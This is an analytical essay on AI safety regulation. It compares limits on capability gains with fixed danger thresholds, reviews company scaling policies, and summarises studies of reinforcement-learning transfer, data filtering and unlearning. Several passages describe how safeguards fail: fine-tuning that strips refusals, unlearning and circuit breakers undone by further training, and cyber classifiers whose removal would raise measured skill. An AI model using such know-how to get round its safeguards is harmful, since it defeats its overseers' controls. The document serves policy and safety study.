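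Cybench, one of the two cyber tests, is already mostly uninformative for the strongest models, which leaves ExploitBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about seven months ahead of trend in cyber, essentially saturates Cybench. If all 59 benchmarks had equal weight, *w* for one test would be 1.7%, and the earlier example would allow a hidden gain of 60 points. A model can also enter the index with as few as four benchmark scores, none of which has to be in cyber.

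In practice, the largest possible hidden jump is probably smaller, because a model that gets better at hacking may also do better on programming tests. But this overlap may not be large enough to make a general index safe as the only limit. Epoch had to add 34 cyber benchmarks to the pool for its separate cyber index.

### Three ways to limit a step

A limit could apply to the mean gain, the largest gain in any domain, or the gain in each hazardous domain. The table applies these rules to six invented models, each scored on 20 equally weighted domains. In this example, regulators have listed cyber, biology and AI research as hazardous. The limit is 2 points for the mean gain and 5 points for the gain in a single domain.

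| Invented model | Gains over its predecessor | Mean gain | Cap on the mean | Cap on the largest gain | Cap on each hazardous domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.5 in every domain | 1.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hacker | 19 in cyber, 1 elsewhere | 1.9 | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Translator | 19 in translation, 1 elsewhere | 1.9 | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| Persuader | 19 in persuasion, 1 elsewhere | 1.9 | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
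| All-rounder | 1 in each hazardous domain, 3 elsewhere | 2.7 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Triple | 4.5 in each hazardous domain, 1 elsewhere | 1.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The cap on the mean wrongly lets the Hacker through and stops the All-rounder, whose hazardous skills have hardly changed. A cap on the largest gain stops the Hacker, but it also stops the Translator. Separate limits stop the Hacker and let the Translator through, because they depend on which skill has jumped.

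But domain limits would not stop the Persuader, because nobody put persuasion on the list. A model that can manipulate people at scale might be very dangerous, and the cap on the largest gain would have stopped it. The rules could be combined by having a large gain in an unlisted skill trigger a review of whether it belongs on the list, while keeping the automatic stop for listed domains. The Translator would then face a short delay.

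All three rules allow the Triple, even though its skills in three hazardous domains have risen together. If moderate abilities can combine into a dangerous one, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests, this model deserves a closer look. Regulators could add a tighter limit on the average gain across the hazardous domains alone. A limit of 3 points, for instance, would stop the Triple, which averages 4.5, and still allow the All-rounder.

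The result also depends on how finely people divide skills. Morris and colleagues warn that too few categories can conceal spikes and too many become unwieldy. One American list of work activities has 232 entries, and a European list of skills has about 14,000. With that many categories, almost any new model would probably improve enough in at least one to exceed a cap on the largest gain.

If the domains are very broad, averaging can still hide a large gain within one of them. Cyber, for example, includes both finding software flaws and building exploits for them. If a cyber score weights these two skills equally and its gain is limited to 5 points, one skill can gain 9 points when the other gains 1. This is much tighter than the same limit on the mean of 20 domains, which would allow one domain to gain 81 points if the others each gained 1. But the two skills would still need separate scores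 if either could become dangerous without much change in the other.

Even a worst-case score can involve averaging. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assessing models under the European Union's AI rules. It lets users choose between a mean safety score and a worst-case one. The worst-case setting keeps the model's lowest score on each test item but then averages those scores across a group of items, so one very bad result among many good ones can still have little effect on the group's score.

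Another idea is to measure how uneven a model's skills are. Morris and colleagues propose a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's scores across skills after comparing each with human performance. A large change in the index between models could be a warning sign, but it does not show which skill has changed, so the Hacker and the Translator would look the same if they started from the same even profile. The index can also fall while a dangerous skill rises. In Morris and colleagues' two-skill example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at both mathematics and visual puzzles, but jaggedness fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the weaker skill improved more. They also capped scores in that example at three standard deviations from the human average, so any gain beyond that point would not register.

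### If skills usually rise together

A supporter of one overall limit can accept this arithmetic and reply that real models don't look like the Hacker. If skills rise together, a model that gains 1 point nearly everywhere will rarely gain 19 points in cyber.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, tested how well a single capability number could reproduce 179 models' benchmark scores. The number explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but like the earlier correlations, it concerns levels of capability, not gains from one model to the next.

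Several Claude models also did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, which resembles the "Claudiness" Burnham found. Ho and colleagues write that one number "of course" cannot cleanly capture capability, and that they used one mainly for simplicity.

Even when a model's overall gain and its cyber gain are strongly correlated, knowing the first leaves much uncertainty about the second. If the relationship is roughly linear with correlation *r*, knowing the overall gain reduces the standard deviation of the cyber gain to √(1 − r²) times its original value. That is 71% of the original value for a correlation of 0.7 and 44% for a correlation of 0.9.

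Rare jumps also add up over many releases. If one step in 20 hides a dangerous jump, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such jump in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real frequency is unknown and could be much lower. But the small-steps argument depends on every step being survivable, so an overall limit that works most of the time isn't enough.

If skills rise together, gains in cyber and biology would stay close to the overall gain, and separate limits would seldom stop a model that a single limit allowed, apart from false alarms caused by measurement error. The main drawback would be additional testing. But if one dangerous skill rises much more than overall capability, only the separate limits would catch the jump. That seems a good reason to run the extra tests until somebody can show that large hidden jumps don't happen.

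### Whether many limits would stop harmless progress

The list of limits need not be long. This matters because each new limit gives a regulator another reason to hold up a model, so a long list could slow AI down even when nothing dangerous has changed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers three domains: cyber, biology and automated AI research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a longer list that also includes chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, and the ability to act autonomously. Even seven limits would not restrict how fast most skills improve.

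The limits would not all have to be equally strict. CSIS notes that cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, while making a pathogen or a nuclear weapon also requires materials and specialised facilities. A gain in cyber skill can therefore lead to harm more directly. A regulator might reasonably allow larger capability gains in domains where physical barriers are strong, and tighten the limit if those barriers weaken.

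The harder problem is that the same skill can be useful and dangerous. Writing an exploit draws on ordinary programming ability, so a strict cyber limit might also hold back better programming tools. It could also hurt defenders. CSIS reports that AI systems in an American government competition found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. CSIS therefore warns against restricting cyber-capable AI too heavily and wants defenders to get it before attackers do.

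A step limit can leave room for this, because exceeding it doesn't have to mean a ban. The developer could first give the model to a small group of defenders under close supervision while testers study what it can do. That would still delay some useful work, especially for models that are good at both programming and hacking. But the All-rounder and the Translator could both go ahead without waiting for those tests, whereas either a cap on the mean or a cap on the largest gain would hold up at least one of them.

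## The case for fixed danger thresholds instead of step limits

People who prefer danger thresholds object to step limits, both overall and by domain. They argue that a system is dangerous because of what it can do, regardless of how much it improved on its predecessor. In their view, the size of the last step matters only for deciding when to test again.

Suppose cyber skill becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and a domain limit allows gains of up to 5 points. A model that rises from 10 to 30 breaks the limit but is still harmless, while one that rises from 58 to 61 stays within the limit but has become dangerous. Even if the limit forces frequent tests, testers need to know which results should worry them.

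A danger threshold provides that standard. It also focuses safety work where the danger is, because a model far below the threshold can improve quickly without delay. Such thresholds are already common. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a METR count of twelve published company policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Nine of the twelve also specified how often to run tests, and step size usually helps determine that frequency.

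### How companies use steps to schedule tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) combined thresholds and steps more precisely than most policies. Its thresholds included the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached either one needed stronger safeguards.

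Anthropic did not have to run the full set of tests on every model. It had to do so when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them, which meant at least one of the following:

- The model was better at automated tests in "risk-relevant domains", by "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

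Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) used the same wording. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with three times the computing power, and its new methods get 1.5 times as much out of each unit, effective compute has risen 4.5-fold. In practice, a developer has to work backwards from performance and estimate how much more computing power the old model would have needed to match the new one.

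The policy mentioned domains but did not measure the step separately in each one. According to a footnote, Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a "weighted aggregation of datasets" relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. Unrelated skills such as translation don't count, but slow progress in coding could still offset a jump in biology.

Anthropic also planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so this trigger could miss gains from post-training. The six-month deadline was meant to catch those gains, and Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that it used calendar time because it had no better measure. The deadline would often have arrived before a fourfold rise in effective compute. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives the example of effective compute rising ninefold per year. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes 12 × ln 4 / ln 9, or about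 7.6 months.

Exceeding a trigger started a comprehensive assessment but did not stop development. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The one hint of a true step limit was in another footnote. When a model was only just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

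### What replaced Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped both triggers. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, a phrase the policy does not quantify. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic compares the new model with all the models whose biological and chemical, misalignment or automated-research risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic finds that the misalignment or automated-research risks of a model it uses only internally significantly exceed those of earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

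The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set a three-month testing interval to account for fine-tuning. Anthropic doubled the interval the following year because it had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A very tight step limit could have the same effect, especially if each domain triggers its own tests.

Version 3.4 also contains a danger threshold that is in effect a limit on speed. A model line crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Anthropic defines this doubling as twice the progress per year in "aggregate capabilities", so the ninefold rise in its example would become 81-fold. It says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Replacing step limits with thresholds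 would therefore still require measuring the rate of overall progress, at least for this domain.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also moved from fixed multiples to judgement. Under the first edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 edition calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It keeps separate danger thresholds for each domain, called critical capability levels, with alert levels below them.

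OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The 2025 version covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it, and if it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have them during development.

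Both frameworks set domain-specific thresholds, but the trigger for testing is mostly general. This works if the company tests every hazardous domain whenever the trigger is met. A jump in one domain can still go undetected if it comes from a minor update that nobody thinks is worth testing.

### What governments have required

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a step limit by domain. It spares a developer some of the most demanding evaluations if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risks. The developer compares the models separately for each risk. The new model must not score higher on any relevant quick benchmark, except for minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference likely to make the new model more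 dangerous. Because the benchmark condition applies to every relevant benchmark, flat scores on the others cannot offset a sharp gain on one. However, the developer decides which benchmarks are relevant and which gains are minor.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, took a cruder approach and set thresholds for computing power. Developers had to report on a model's training, security and safety tests if they used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, or more than 10²³ if they trained it primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was there because a small specialised model might be as worrying as a huge general one. But neither threshold measured a model's capability or its gain over the previous model. A general model trained on a modest share of biological data was subject to the higher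 threshold, however capable it was in biology.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

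Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Such a company would have to publish new test results whenever it released a model for general use that was "materially more capable" than its earlier ones in any one of the four areas, such as cyber. The gain in capability would only require disclosure, while the power to block a model would depend on how dangerous it was.

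This proposal goes further than Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold as of July 2026. Version 2.2 listed cyber only as a subject for "ongoing assessment", and version 3.0 removed the category. The proposal does not define "materially". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar complaint about a plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. It found that OpenAI had specified how to override state laws in far more detail than the thresholds or the methods for measuring them.

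| Rule | What triggers a new test or report | Overall or by domain? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation | One aggregate of risk-relevant skills | Full assessment against the thresholds |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Every three to six months, or a "significantly more capable" model | Overall for released models, by risk for internal ones | Published risk analysis |
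| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Overall | Tests in each domain |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New model, or a material gain in a later version | Mostly overall, by judgement | Further risk assessment |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than twofold effective compute, or a major breakthrough | Overall | Tests in each tracked category |
| OpenAI, 2025 | New frontier model, or an unexpectedly large gain | Mostly overall, by judgement | Tests in each tracked category |
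| EU Code of Practice | More than a minor gain over the reference model | By domain | Full evaluations |
| US Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Total computing power, with a lower level for biology | Report to the government |
| Anthropic's proposal, 2026 | "Materially more capable" in any of four areas | By domain | Published test results |

### Turning thresholds into numbers

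Phrases such as "significantly help" are hard for an outsider to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to replace them with minimum thresholds that every company could share and auditors could verify. For cyber and biology, it starts from the expected harm of each kind of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

The expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $5 million in harm. The expected annual harm is then $100 million. If AI increases the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected annual harm rises by $200 million, to $300 million.

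The added harm also depends on who can use the model. If access controls cut exposure to a tenth of its level under public access, AI adds only $20 million in harm. The same skill might therefore be acceptable in a model that a few vetted companies use but unacceptable in one that anybody can download. Neither a step limit nor a threshold accounts for this difference if it is based only on capability.

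Public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year, by the paper's estimate. Controls would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm down to $1 billion. These figures are illustrative because they depend heavily on the researchers' own assumptions. The baseline for worldwide cybercrime damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the estimates leave out AI's help to defenders.

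A model crosses the paper's lowest cyber threshold, which does not depend on those figures, by completing an entire 32-step attack on a simulated company network within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. To guard against a lucky result, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval it uses, one success is always enough. More attempts therefore make crossing the threshold much more likely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The paper calls for fixing the number of attempts in advance, and a regulator would have to set it fairly high.

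The paper could not set a usable threshold for biology. It divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and estimates the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each stage. AI already helps a lot with gathering information, but this may barely change the overall chance if an attacker still fails at the laboratory or delivery stages. No existing test combines coverage of all the stages, room for higher scores and support across the field. There is also no record of sophisticated modern attacks to check the estimates against.

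For automated AI research, the paper uses a rate of progress instead of an estimate of harm. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace "for several months". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which the paper assumes lasts a year. If r is normal progress per year, Anthropic's threshold amounts to (2 − 1)r of extra progress, and OpenAI's amounts to (5 − 1)r × m/12 after m months. The two are equal when m is 3, so the paper proposes a shared threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

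It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Anthropic's version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, the Claude models gained about 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. The gain between them works out to 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the earlier rate and well short of five times. This exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the policy also requires automation to be a plausible cause, and the gain was measured over 134 days, much less than a year.

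Five times the normal rate would be about 82 points a year, or 20 points in three months, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. The proposed threshold would allow very large steps, which is perhaps unavoidable for a minimum that all companies are meant to accept. The ECI is an overall index, so it could also miss a jump in AI research skill. The paper acknowledges that its measure is backward-looking, since the gain it records came before the new model was available to help with research.

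### When one step crosses the whole distance

A threshold gives no warning if a single step up in capability takes a model from well below it to well above it. The 32-step attack shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps and has the same chance of success at each. At 90% per step, it completes the attack about 3% of the time, at 95% about 19%, and at 98% about 52%. A slight improvement at each step can therefore take a model from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not.

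Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its 10 attempts at the attack, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days later, completed 6 of 10. Opus 4.6 may not have been far below the threshold, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be luck. The average number of completed steps rose less abruptly, from 16 to 22, so a measure of partial progress might have given some warning.

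A defender of thresholds can argue that a large step does no harm if the developer tests the new model before releasing it. This argument works well for misuse by the public, but less well for automated AI research or loss of control, because a model could cause harm inside the company before testing is finished. Safeguards also take time to build. If a new model is unexpectedly above a threshold, the developer has to hold it back until the safeguards are ready, and competition gives the developer a strong reason to release it sooner.

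The usual remedy is a safety margin, which means acting at an alert level some way below the threshold. If T is the threshold, g the largest gain that could occur before the next test and e the largest measurement error, the alert level should be no higher than

A = T − g − e.

With a threshold of 60, a maximum gain of 5 and an error of 3, the alert level is 52. A model that scores 51 would not trigger an alert. If its successor gained 19 points, like the invented Hacker model, it would reach 70 without any warning. Allowing for a gain that large would lower the alert level to 38, and the developer might then have to pay for strong safeguards long before it needed them.

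The margin therefore depends on an estimate of how large a step in that domain can be, and a step limit needs the same estimate. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin in effective compute, an overall measure, and the company dropped it in 2024. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large the margin should be. Version 2.2 of the policy instead called for informal forecasts of how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

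A rule could also make the permitted step depend on the distance to the threshold. A model with a score of c could gain at most T − c − e before the next full test. With the same threshold and error, a model at 10 could gain 47 points, while a model at 50 could gain only 7. This rule would allow the harmless rise from 10 to 30 but not the rise from 58 to 61. Anthropic's footnote about models just below a threshold follows the same logic.

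A fixed threshold works only where someone can say what level is dangerous. That may soon be possible in cyber, but in biology, researchers who tried to define a shared threshold could not produce one that regulators could use today. A step limit only requires testers to compare a new model with its predecessor on the same tasks. Until there is a credible threshold for biology, a limit on gains in that domain may be more practical.

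## Can training raise one hazardous skill and leave the rest behind?

The case for separate limits assumes that a hazardous skill can rise much faster than a model's other skills. Experiments on fairly small models give good evidence that training can raise one skill largely by itself. The evidence that developers do this with hazardous skills in practice is weaker. It is disputed whether the largest known jump, in the cyber skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, came about this way.

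### How reinforcement learning strengthens a skill

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers seems the most likely kind of training to raise one hazardous skill much more than others, because the developer chooses the tasks. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Over thousands of problems, the approaches that led to successes become more common.

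If all 16 attempts fail, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16, while a model that succeeds once in 20 has a 56% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on skills a model already has in a rudimentary form. General progress in coding could make a model succeed at a hacking task often enough to learn from it, and direct training on the task could then raise its success rate quickly.

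Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training teaches a model to do things it could not already do. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and untrained versions of the same models, giving each many attempts per problem. On a mathematics competition, the smaller model's untrained version caught up with its trained version when each had 64 attempts, so training had mostly made an existing ability more reliable. On logic grid puzzles, which are probably rarer in pre-training text, training extended the range of problems the model could solve at all. Either change could be dangerous, even greater reliability alone, because an attack that works nearly every time is much more useful than one that works once in 64 attempts.

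### Why cyber tasks are easier to check than laboratory biology

Cheng and colleagues also show how much depends on checking the model's answers. They assembled 92,000 training problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables. A program checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and code by running it against a set of tests. Answers to science questions are often too open-ended for either method, so the researchers used a second AI model to judge them. Because the science questions and the judge were both less reliable, they filtered that domain more strictly, keeping only 1.6% of the 232,000 science questions they had collected, compared with about a third of the 162,000 mathematics problems.

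Success at cyber tasks, like success at coding, is easy to check. In a hacking competition, the model either finds the hidden string of text or doesn't. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program handles its memory, are "particularly easy to verify" because standard tools detect them automatically. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such flaws that an earlier Claude model had found, and all of them were real. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, calls cyberattacks almost the perfect task for this kind of training, because judging whether an attack has worked is much easier than devising one, and the internet has an enormous supply of free software to practise on.

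Some cyber skills are harder to check. A program can confirm that a model broke into a test machine, but not that the same attack would go unnoticed on a company's live network.

Laboratory biology is harder still. Answers about published facts can be checked, but the only sure way to find out whether a laboratory procedure works is to carry it out, which takes materials, skilled people and often days or weeks. No developer can run 16 attempts at each of thousands of experiments. Even written tests take a lot of expert time. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting for which OpenAI asked biologists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used themselves. After quality checks, the test had 52 procedures with three questions each. If reinforcement learning produces a sudden jump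 in one hazardous domain, that domain is therefore more likely to be cyber than practical laboratory skill.

### Whether gains in one domain spread to others

The most direct way to find out whether skills rise together is to train a model in one domain and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and another on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The solutions came from a stronger model. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind. The tests of other reasoning cover science, coding, planning and medicine, and the non-reasoning tests include following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

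| Kind of test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

With reinforcement learning, practice in mathematics raised scores in all three groups, which supports using a single overall measure. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raised mathematics by 22 points and cut the non-reasoning average by more than half. The fine-tuned model's average across all 12 tests rose by only 4 points, so it would have met a 5-point cap on the average gain.

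Reinforcement learning also spread its gains less evenly than the averages suggest. Most of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The copies trained on worked solutions reached similar scores on that test, so part of the rise may come from a raw model learning to answer in the required form. On the other three reasoning tests, the average gain was 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

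Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models released by other developers. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains. The training method predicted whether gains would carry over better than model size or design did. Gains carried over consistently better in models trained with reinforcement learning.

Cheng and colleagues found that the domain matters too. They trained copies of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 3,000 problems from a single domain and tested each copy on all six. The copies improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different domain, but improved substantially at logic, program prediction and tables only when trained on that same domain. They think this is because pre-training text contains a great deal of mathematics,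 code and science, so the models already have knowledge in those domains that training on any kind of reasoning can draw out.

On logic grid puzzles, the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including puzzles of this type, scored 39 out of 100. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, mainly on mathematics and science, scored between 0.1 and 1.

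Training in other domains helped with easy mathematics and coding tests but helped much less with hard ones. Cheng and colleagues also trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored about 6 points higher than the first on two competition tests but 9 points lower on a basic programming test. Its average across the seven reported tests was only 0.8 points higher.

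Neither study tested hacking, but their results suggest that elementary hacking skill will probably rise with general coding practice, because hacking draws heavily on code, which pre-training text covers well. Expert-level exploits are more like the hard tests, where most of the improvement came from practice in the domain itself. The studies may also understate how narrow a gain can be, because Cheng and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best average across all the tasks, which favours broad improvement.

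These results come from models that were far smaller than the leading ones and worked without tools. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that earlier transfer studies, including both of these, trained models only to reason in text. A cyber agent spends most of its time running commands and reading the results. Skill at handling tools might carry over from ordinary programming to hacking more readily than mathematical reasoning does. If so, cyber skill would follow general progress more closely.

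### What worst-case training did to an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber, to find out how far an attacker could get. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

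The biology copy improved substantially on many tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the loss of refusals and to web browsing rather than to new skill. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the experts' baseline. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the copy still fell short of human experts, even though part of its training had targeted that skill.

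The training barely improved the model's cyber skills. Its score on professional-level competition challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In full attacks on simulated networks, every version scored 0% unless it received hints. The researchers tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either domain.

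The failure in cyber supports the view that dangerous skills depend on general ones, because most of the copy's mistakes had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and further cyber training did not fix these weaknesses.

Direct cyber training might improve a stronger model much faster, if that model sometimes succeeded at the harder tasks and had thousands of realistic ones to practise on. Wallace and colleagues had only 264 practice challenges, none involving previously unknown flaws in real software. Their model also could not complete the harder tasks, and reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen when every attempt fails.

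### Removing hazardous knowledge from a model

Researchers can also test whether skills are separable by removing one and seeing what else changes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full collection of text. For another, they used a keyword list to remove documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, about 8% of the total, then trained the model on as much text as the first.

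O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a 2024 benchmark whose multiple-choice questions cover harmless facts related to dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so they used stricter versions. In one, the model did not see the answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On general tests, including 53 academic subjects outside biology, the filtered and unfiltered models scored about the same.

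This is the clearest evidence that training can change a model's capability in one hazardous domain alone, because the models differed only in their training text. If a company released the filtered model first and the unfiltered one as its successor, an overall index would barely change, even though the successor had gained hazardous knowledge.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models' scores stayed low. This attack was large by the standards of earlier research, but it used less than 0.1% as much text as the models had already learned from. Biological knowledge may therefore depend more on what goes into pre-training than on a short round of training afterwards.

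This evidence is limited because the models were small and the tests covered facts, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. The filtered models could also answer well when given the relevant passage, so a search tool might restore much of what the filter had removed. Cyber skill would probably be harder to filter out, because hacking relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

A smaller reduction made no clear difference. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's pre-training data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general scores and no such reduction, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways. The reduction may have had little effect because the remaining text still contained most of the same facts.

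Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, has been less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods. They also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material. It initially worked about as well as filtering but quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. An update on harmless text could therefore sharply raise a hazardous score without a comparable gain in general ability. A developer who relied on unlearning to stay within a domain limit would have to repeat the tests after every update, however minor.

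### Whether developers single out hazardous skills

Developers improve some skills more than others. The open mathematics models that Huan and colleagues tested are examples, and Pachocki has acknowledged that OpenAI prioritizes some skills. The evidence is harder to interpret for hazardous skills, because a model that appears better at hacking may only refuse less often.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Claude Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains that classifier programs detect cyber requests to Fable 5 and pass them to Opus 4.8. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore comes from the safeguards and doesn't show that Fable 5 is less skilled. If Anthropic switched off the classifiers, Fable 5's measured cyber score could jump without any new training.

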